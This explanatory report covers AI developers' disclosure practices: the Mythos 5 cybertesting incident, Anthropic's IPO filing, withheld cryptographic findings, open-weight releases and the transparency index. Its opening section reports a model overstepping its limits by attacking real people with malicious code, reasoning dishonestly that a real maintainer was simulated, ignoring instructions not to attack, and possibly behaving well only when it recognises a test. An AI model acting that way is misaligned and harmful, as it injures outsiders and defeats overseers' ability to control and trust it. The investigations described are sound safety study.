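Anthropic's first public comment, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about testing in general and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable AI agents safely. Its full account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came on 23 October and confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and that these affected real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World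 Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company was by then much more critical of its model, and describes severe overreach and dishonesty.

AISI published its own analysis the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the incident in simulation and reached the same diagnosis as Anthropic had in September. They asked models whether the software maintainer was real and checked the models' reasons. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability can't explain the errors. All of the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a merely confused model should sometimes have made mistakes in the other direction.

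AISI studied a different incident from the one in Anthropic's September study, so this is not a strict replication. In some ways that makes the agreement more convincing, because two teams with different transcripts found that the same model reasons its way towards finishing the task.

### What the outside investigators added

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after they told it that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it separately, it said that attacking would harm a real person. Anthropic's claim that the model stops when the evidence is unambiguous therefore seems a little too reassuring, at least for this incident.

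They also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios, and six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, more than any model except Mythos 5, although it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Mythos 5 might therefore attack more often where those obstacles are missing.

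Both organisations tested three of the same Claude models in simulations:

| Model | Anthropic: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 80% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | about 30% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different things. Anthropic used a task that no model could solve within the rules, which probably pushed its figures up. Anthropic's newer models look much better in AISI's figures than in Anthropic's own, yet AISI is more sceptical of the improvement.

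AISI's doubts come from how often the models recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, which may be why they behaved well. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training are part of the reason. It found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies the cause of the good behaviour as the main disagreement between the two accounts. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither organisation has an experiment that separates them.

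AISI suspects that training that rewards finishing the task causes the behaviour, but it had no access to Anthropic's training records and calls its evidence indirect. Anthropic had the records, but nobody outside the company can check what it found in them. It reports finding examples of biased reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

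Outside investigation also depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI did test the model for its October analysis, but warnings are more useful before release.

AISI posted its analysis as a preprint in November. A count of papers would therefore include one about the affair from AISI and none from Anthropic, although Anthropic's four reports contain most of what the public knows about how it trained the models.

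### The prospectus

Anthropic made its most complete financial disclosure because it wanted to sell shares. Before offering shares to the American public, a company normally has to file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the statement contains a false claim or omits something important, so the company has a strong reason to be accurate.

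Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft IPO prospectus in June 2026. The press obtained a copy in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). The public version, released on 26 October, showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, called it the first full look at the company's economics.

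The loss is less alarming than it sounds because, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nearly all of it came from revaluing notes the company had issued, whose cost on paper rose with its share price. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it holds. To meet that commitment, it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, which makes it harder to delay a model that its own tests suggest is unsafe. Its system cards include the results of those tests but not how much the company would lose by waiting.

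The filing also shows who could make Anthropic wait. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. He also notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, which is consistent with its August statement, where it asked for a mechanism that would bind the whole industry.

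Legal liability doesn't guarantee candour about danger. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, counts 94 pages of risks in the filing. Companies list every risk they can so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one, so readers can't tell much from the list's length about which risks worry management. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

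The business plan may be the most revealing part. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core strategy as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that strategy fails. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would generally keep capabilities research like this private to avoid speeding up the field, and this is now also the research it most needs to keep from competitors.

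## Findings withheld as dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

When AI developers withhold research, they usually don't disclose that it exists. Occasionally, a lab announces a result but withholds the details because it considers them dangerous. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and OpenAI and Anthropic did it together in December 2026 with weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Both times, outsiders had to decide whether to believe the claims of danger without being able to check them.

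### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a short prompt for a page or more, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what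 to publish. It promised to discuss the question publicly again in six months.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that academics could not study the risks of a model they could not obtain. OpenAI partly addressed this objection in May, when it began what it called a staged release. It planned to publish larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out, and to share the unreleased versions with selected partners.

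| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

These are OpenAI's corrected figures. It had first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

By August, four universities and institutes were studying the model. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the model's typical output was probably less convincing. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

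Detecting the model's text was also difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but judged this too low to rely on alone. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

OpenAI released the full model anyway, nine months after announcing it. Cornell's readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model was also achieving less over time. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others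 had since released larger models and said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case for future developers. MIT Technology Review reported that the company thought the staged release and the partnerships were both worth repeating.

The lack of known misuse does not prove that the original fear was foolish, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time. Nor does it show that the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI's partners had established that people could misuse the model, but not that anyone intended to.

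### The discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards. Those standards are algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

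The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give exact discovery dates. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They had previously expected this to take several more years.

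They told the US government before the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government was the first to make the discoveries public. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

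In a separate notice that day, the NSA sounded more alarmed and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the warnings caused confusion. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

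Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The discovery concerned algorithms in current use, which he declined to name, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

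The confirmations make it very unlikely that the companies invented the discoveries or badly misunderstood them. But they are not fully independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the American agencies consulted the companies when they assessed the threat.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had been much more open about another set of results, which the companies say are unrelated to the secret findings. These results concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. On 16 November Anthropic showed them to members of an independent group of cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break. It published them two weeks later, on the same day as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment found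 that Anthropic's attack on the current standards would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's claim with expert opinion and examine the mathematics themselves. A publication count could include the lattice papers but would omit the secret discoveries, which matter more to systems in use today.

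### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers' standard way of handling dangerous findings is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who discovers a flaw at first tells only the people who can fix it. Once a fix is ready, the researcher publishes the flaw so that users know to update and other experts can learn from it. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if there is no fix. Otherwise a company could leave the flaw unfixed and rely on the researcher's silence.

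This works well for mistakes in software. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The library's developers could correct the code and release an update.

Anthropic and OpenAI followed much of this practice. They reported the weaknesses privately, withheld details that might help an attacker, and recommended switching to existing post-quantum algorithms. Organisations can make the switch without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms.

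But developers can't fix a weakness in mathematics by correcting a few lines of code. Every organisation that relies on an affected algorithm has to replace it, and the companies are withholding the details from most of the people who need to act. Those people know they should hurry, but not which systems to change first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

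Access to the details also seems uneven. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, wrote that his firm had received a briefing but could not share everything yet. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a highly regarded cryptography library, published an analysis based on what he inferred from the NSA's guidance. If he had no better information, the secrecy kept the details from someone whose work could protect a great many users.

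Disclosing the weaknesses to the US government first is another complication, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them, though he stresses that only people with access to classified information can say. If the NSA wanted to keep exploiting them, it would make little sense for it to urge everyone to move faster. Still, coordinated disclosure normally starts by telling someone whose only interest is in fixing the flaw.

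The companies also set no deadline for publication. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, while an American executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. If the companies wait for the slowest organisations, the details could stay secret for almost a decade. Other researchers may well find the weaknesses before then, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

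OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing an older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software security. The analogy was loose because no patch could make the public immune to fake news, and better detectors were only a partial defence.

### When to believe a claim of danger

A lab may say a finding is too dangerous to publish either because it is or because the lab wants to seem powerful. The claim is more credible if an independent body has seen the evidence, if the lab gives a date or condition for release, and if the lab loses something by withholding the finding.

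| | GPT-2 | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examination | Partners had the larger models from May, three months after the announcement | The US government knew before the public did, and Britain called the discovery valid |
| Date or condition for release | A public review after six months, then a plan to release the full model unless partners' findings or misuse changed it | None |
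| Cost to the lab | Small | Faster replacement of its own cryptography, and no scientific credit for the details |

Outside reviewers could settle much more in 2026 than in 2019. A competent team with the details of an attack can determine mathematically whether it weakens an algorithm. The danger of GPT-2 depended on what spammers and propagandists would choose to do, which the responses of Cornell's readers could not show. In February 2019 the public could test only a much smaller version of GPT-2. For the full model, people had to rely on OpenAI's paper and announcement, including samples the company had hand-picked.

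OpenAI did much better on the second condition. It kept its promise to report back after six months, and in August it named the developments that could change its plan. Anthropic and OpenAI could make a similar commitment now, such as publishing once a stated share of internet traffic uses post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse put the British figure at about 70%. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the full text. It would reveal nothing useful today, but once the findings are published, anyone could use it to confirm that the companies had not changed their account.

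The companies' new migration schedule is good evidence that they believe their own warning, because replacing cryptography across a large company in months is expensive and disruptive, and neither would gain much by doing it for show. By contrast, OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, which it was not selling.

### How secrecy can serve commerce

Withholding a result as dangerous can also be good for business. The announcement presents the lab's models to customers and investors as extraordinarily capable, while secrecy keeps rivals from copying the work and critics from checking it. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. It ended both its post announcing GPT-2 and its post releasing the full model by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

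The incentives were much larger in 2026. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies were aiming for potentially record-breaking share offerings. Finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography is an impressive way to demonstrate a product, but an awkward one for companies that, Axios notes, were trying to assure governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

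Anthropic's other work suggests that it withheld the attacks mainly for safety. The findings it withheld are the ones that affect cryptography people rely on now. In July it had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic also published the lattice results, after outside experts had seen them. If it had mainly wanted to hide its methods from competitors, it would have had similar reasons to keep those papers private.

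Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding the discovery dates, because an attacker would learn much less from a date than from the name of an algorithm. But the dates would help competitors estimate how capable the unreleased models were at a given time. They would also let the public check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they said they did.

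## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta: what releasing model weights reveals

OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model about 1,800 times as large, eleven days after announcing it. Moonshot, its Chinese rival DeepSeek and the American company Meta have published weights that anyone can download. Outsiders can test these models far more thoroughly than a paper would allow, but they still depend on the developers to learn how the models were made.

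### What people can do with weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and test it as often as they like. They choose the questions, and the developer doesn't control which results they publish. Their copy of the model also stays the same. When a developer that doesn't release its weights updates or retires a model, other researchers can no longer repeat earlier experiments on it.

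Researchers can also record the values inside the network while it answers and look for patterns that appear, for example, when it states something false. Ivanov's work on base models' losses depended on this kind of access.

People can also train an open-weight model further. A safety researcher can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then measure how much it would help an attacker who had done the same. With a closed model, only testers with special access can try anything similar.

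Even the configuration file that comes with the weights can help test predictions about model design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) made such predictions about future models two days before Moonshot announced K3. Once the file was public, the researchers could check one of them, about the proportions in which models combine different ways of accessing earlier text. K3 fitted the prediction, but it had connections between its layers that their theory did not cover. The release also showed that K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, or just under 4%, a figure Moonshot had not given at launch.

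### What the weights leave out

Training produces a model's weights through a huge number of small adjustments, and nobody can work backwards from the weights to a list of the documents used. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but they can't reconstruct the whole collection this way.

The weights also contain no record of experiments that the developer abandoned, or of what it found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities. They don't show how people use the model either. A closed developer at least has records of conversations on its own service, but when people run their own copies, the developer can't see what they do with them.

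Written documentation could fill some of these gaps, but developers rarely supply enough of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that sets widely used standards for what counts as open source. A full release is possible, since Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code. But a public consortium has less to fear from competitors and copyright claims than a company does.

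### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 with a technical report and six smaller models distilled from R1. The company claimed that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that R1 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them at a time, and has a licence that lets people copy and reuse it freely.

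In its January report, DeepSeek explained the main idea behind the training. It gave a base model mathematics and coding problems with answers that a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each problem and was rewarded for the correct ones. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way but mixed Chinese and English in its answers, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language.

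Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who later reviewed the work, explained to Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* why the base model matters so much. If the model makes 15 attempts and all are wrong, it learns nothing. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

This comes to 14% when p is 1%, 54% when p is 5% and 96% when p is 20%. Another lab could copy DeepSeek's method exactly and still get poor results with a weaker base model. DeepSeek also released its base model, so others could start from the same place, but it said very little about the data that made the model good enough.

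OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a European index of how open AI models are, lists other gaps: no training code, no proper documentation of the data, and a model card that did not discuss risks, biases or limitations.

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 report. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

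| Subject | January 2025 | With the Nature paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the base model | 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text | Web pages and e-books, some containing answers written by OpenAI's models |
| Cost of turning the base model into R1 | Not given | $294,000 |
| Safety | No discussion of risks in the model card | Further information in response to reviewers |

The $294,000 figure, which attracted a lot of attention, covers only the cost of the last stage of the work. DeepSeek had also spent about $6 million on the base model, so the last stage accounted for less than 5% of the combined total.

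DeepSeek still did not publish the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives R1 no points on ten of twelve questions about how the company obtained its data. DeepSeek did not name its main public datasets, the companies that licensed data to it or the program it used to collect web pages. Someone had asked for the program's name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and got no reply. DeepSeek earned the other two points for explaining how it used AI models to generate training examples, which the Nature paper had made clearer.

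The missing data matter because some OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, could not be completely sure this was true, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such copying. Those attempts make DeepSeek's account more plausible, but they can't show how the company trained R1.

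A publication count could record all this as a preprint and a journal article, or as one paper if it merged the two. It would not include the weights, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by the day the Nature paper came out.

### What came with Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training software, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. This was more than DeepSeek had offered with R1, whose repository contained no training code.

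K3 was close to the best closed models. On one test of professional work it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and on another it came second to Claude Fable 5. Outsiders could therefore study a model near the frontier directly, without waiting for a closed developer to give access.

Few people have the equipment to run Kimi K3 themselves. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of them. Most people who want to test K3 have to pay a company to run it, and they usually can't inspect its internals or be sure which version they are using.

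Moonshot also had a commercial reason to release the weights. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies could now run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. K3's licence sets extra conditions for larger businesses that sell access to the model, but these should matter little to a university that wants to test it.

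### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta used to publish both weights and detailed papers. Its 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed the sources of the training data and each one's share. A 2024 paper on Llama 3 was about 90 pages long and gave the amount of computing power it took to train the largest version.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but no technical report. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that the model's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. People could test Llama 4 on new questions, but a full account of the training data would have addressed the allegations more directly.

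Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score on the transparency index fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. Stricter criteria in 2025 explain part of the drop in Meta's score but probably not most of it, since two of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions improved and four others lost fewer than 10 points. Meta was, however, one of only three companies out of thirteen to disclose any of the key information about environmental impact.

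Meta then stopped releasing the weights of its best model. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

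The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Far more people can examine Glimmer than K3, but they learn about a small model rather than Meta's most capable one.

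Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. It had launched that model with closed weights five days earlier. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the new policy mainly as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control. He also reports that Meta planned an independent board to help govern model releases. If the board publishes its reasons, outsiders could learn why Meta releases some models and keeps others closed.

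### Are open developers more transparent?

Developers that release model weights are more transparent on average than those that do not. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five that release weights had higher average scores than the eight that do not, both overall and in every broad area the index covers.

But IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the open developers' higher average. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only developer to give enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. The other three open developers, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), averaged just under 30, about ten points below the average for all thirteen companies. DeepSeek was the median open developer, so the fact that a company releases weights is not a reason to expect it to be especially forthcoming about anything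 else.

The comparison also can't show that releasing weights makes a company more transparent. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and in the index such companies disclosed far more than those with consumer products. IBM's customers may want to know where the training data came from, whether or not they can download the model.

### The case for open weights

The best argument for open weights is that they greatly limit selective publication about a model's behaviour. DeepMind scientists alleged that the company held back research showing weaker performance by its models. If Gemini's weights were public, other researchers could run the same tests and publish the results. A developer can still write a flattering system card for an open model, but anyone with the hardware can check the card's claims.

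Open weights also let people test a model for things its developer never thought of. No system card can cover every language, profession or type of misuse, and a hospital or a small country's government may care about cases that a developer has little reason to test. Ghosh similarly argues that companies should release what others need to verify their work and build on it.

Outsiders can do a lot with a release like R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by it in some way. People who run R1 can read everything it writes before its final answer, which users of OpenAI's models normally can't. Kambhampati doubts that this text reveals how R1 solves a problem, because the training rewarded everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including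 dead ends. But researchers with the weights can test his doubts by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Missing risk reports

Access to the weights is a poor substitute for the developer's own risk tests. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, time and money, and outsiders can usually begin only after the release. R1's peer-reviewed paper, which added safety information, appeared almost eight months after the model. A system card on release day would have been much more useful to the people who made those 10.9 million downloads.

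Developers also know things about training that outsiders can't recover later. When AISI investigated Claude Mythos 5's attacks, it would have needed Anthropic's records to see which behaviour the training had rewarded, even with the model's weights.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can add a filter, ban abusive users or withdraw the model if it discovers a dangerous ability. Once a developer has released the weights, it can remove the files from its own page, but it can't delete other people's copies. Safety researchers benefit from being able to train the model further, but criminals can use the same kind of training to remove its refusals. A licence will not deter someone who already intends to break the law.

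How much harm this does depends partly on what attackers could get elsewhere. Mozilla estimates that open models match the abilities of closed ones about four months later. If one developer keeps its weights private, another may soon release an equally capable model, as happened with GPT-2. Four months could still be valuable if companies used the time to fix security flaws that the new models can find.

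Nobody can undo a release of model weights, so testing for risks beforehand matters even more for open developers than for closed ones. If OpenAI finds a serious problem a month after launch, it can change the model for everyone who uses its service. DeepSeek or Moonshot could publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one would have no reason to switch.

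## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring disclosures instead of papers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave DeepSeek and Meta low scores, rates disclosures instead of counting papers. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that people can build many different products on. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have asked 100 questions of or about each major developer and given a point for each satisfactory answer.

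The latest edition came out in December 2025. It scores models from the first half of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which the labs have since replaced. The scores are therefore evidence of the labs' habits in 2025 and may not apply to their newest models.

### How the scoring works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls the questions indicators and divides them into three groups. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and what the company does about misuse. Each indicator earns either one point or none.

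In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using only what those companies had published. An AI agent helped with the search, but people decided every score. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company and missed information they had found on eight.

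Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and got no score. One company that declined told the researchers it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A company that expects a bad score can therefore sometimes avoid it by refusing to take part, though xAI refused and still got a bad score.

Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could clarify, correct or update its disclosures. This raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. The average gain was almost as large as the 11-point gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's final scores, so the effort a company puts into this stage can affect its score almost as much as the differences the index is meant to measure.

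### One indicator, two companies

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. A company has to make clear which methods it uses from a list of six, plus a category for anything else. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for its answer about o3, while CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for Claude 4.

| Method | OpenAI on o3 | Anthropic on Claude 4 |
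|---|---|---|
| Using existing public datasets | Unclear | Unclear |
| Crawling the web | Unclear ("publicly available on the internet") | Yes, with its own crawler |
| Using data from its own products | Information from users | Data from users who opted in |
| Licensing data | Information from third-party partners | Non-public data from third parties |
| Having people create or label data | Information from trainers and researchers | Labelling services and paid contractors |
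| Having models generate data | No mention | Data "generated internally" |
| Score | 0 | 1 |

The two answers differ less than their scores do. Anthropic was explicit about its crawler, and the scorers took "generated internally" to mean data from AI models. OpenAI did not mention AI-generated data, and the material it described as "publicly available on the internet" could have come from a crawl or from someone else's dataset. However, OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, in answer to another question and got a point there. Anthropic's answer is a little better, but yes-or-no scoring doesn't show how small the difference is.

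Google lost the same point partly because the words "for example" made it unclear whether its list was complete, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the training data for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a mix of internet information, public and private datasets "and other sources, such as synthetic data". A scorer who had only that sentence and applied the standard used for Google would probably give Anthropic a zero.

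Companies can also earn some points without supplying the information. On the indicator for what a developer pays for licensed data, the scorers accept a statement that a contract forbids disclosure. On energy and water use, they accept an explanation of what the company doesn't know and why. These rules are fair to a small developer that rents its computers, but a company that scores 60 may have given the public fewer than 60 facts.

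### The 2025 scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest in 2025 with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. OpenAI's score was the median among the thirteen companies but below the average, which IBM's score raised.

The totals hide large differences between topics. The table gives the share of available points that each lab earned in some of them.

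| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and contents of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 0% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Information about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
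| How people use the model | 60% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 60% | 69% |

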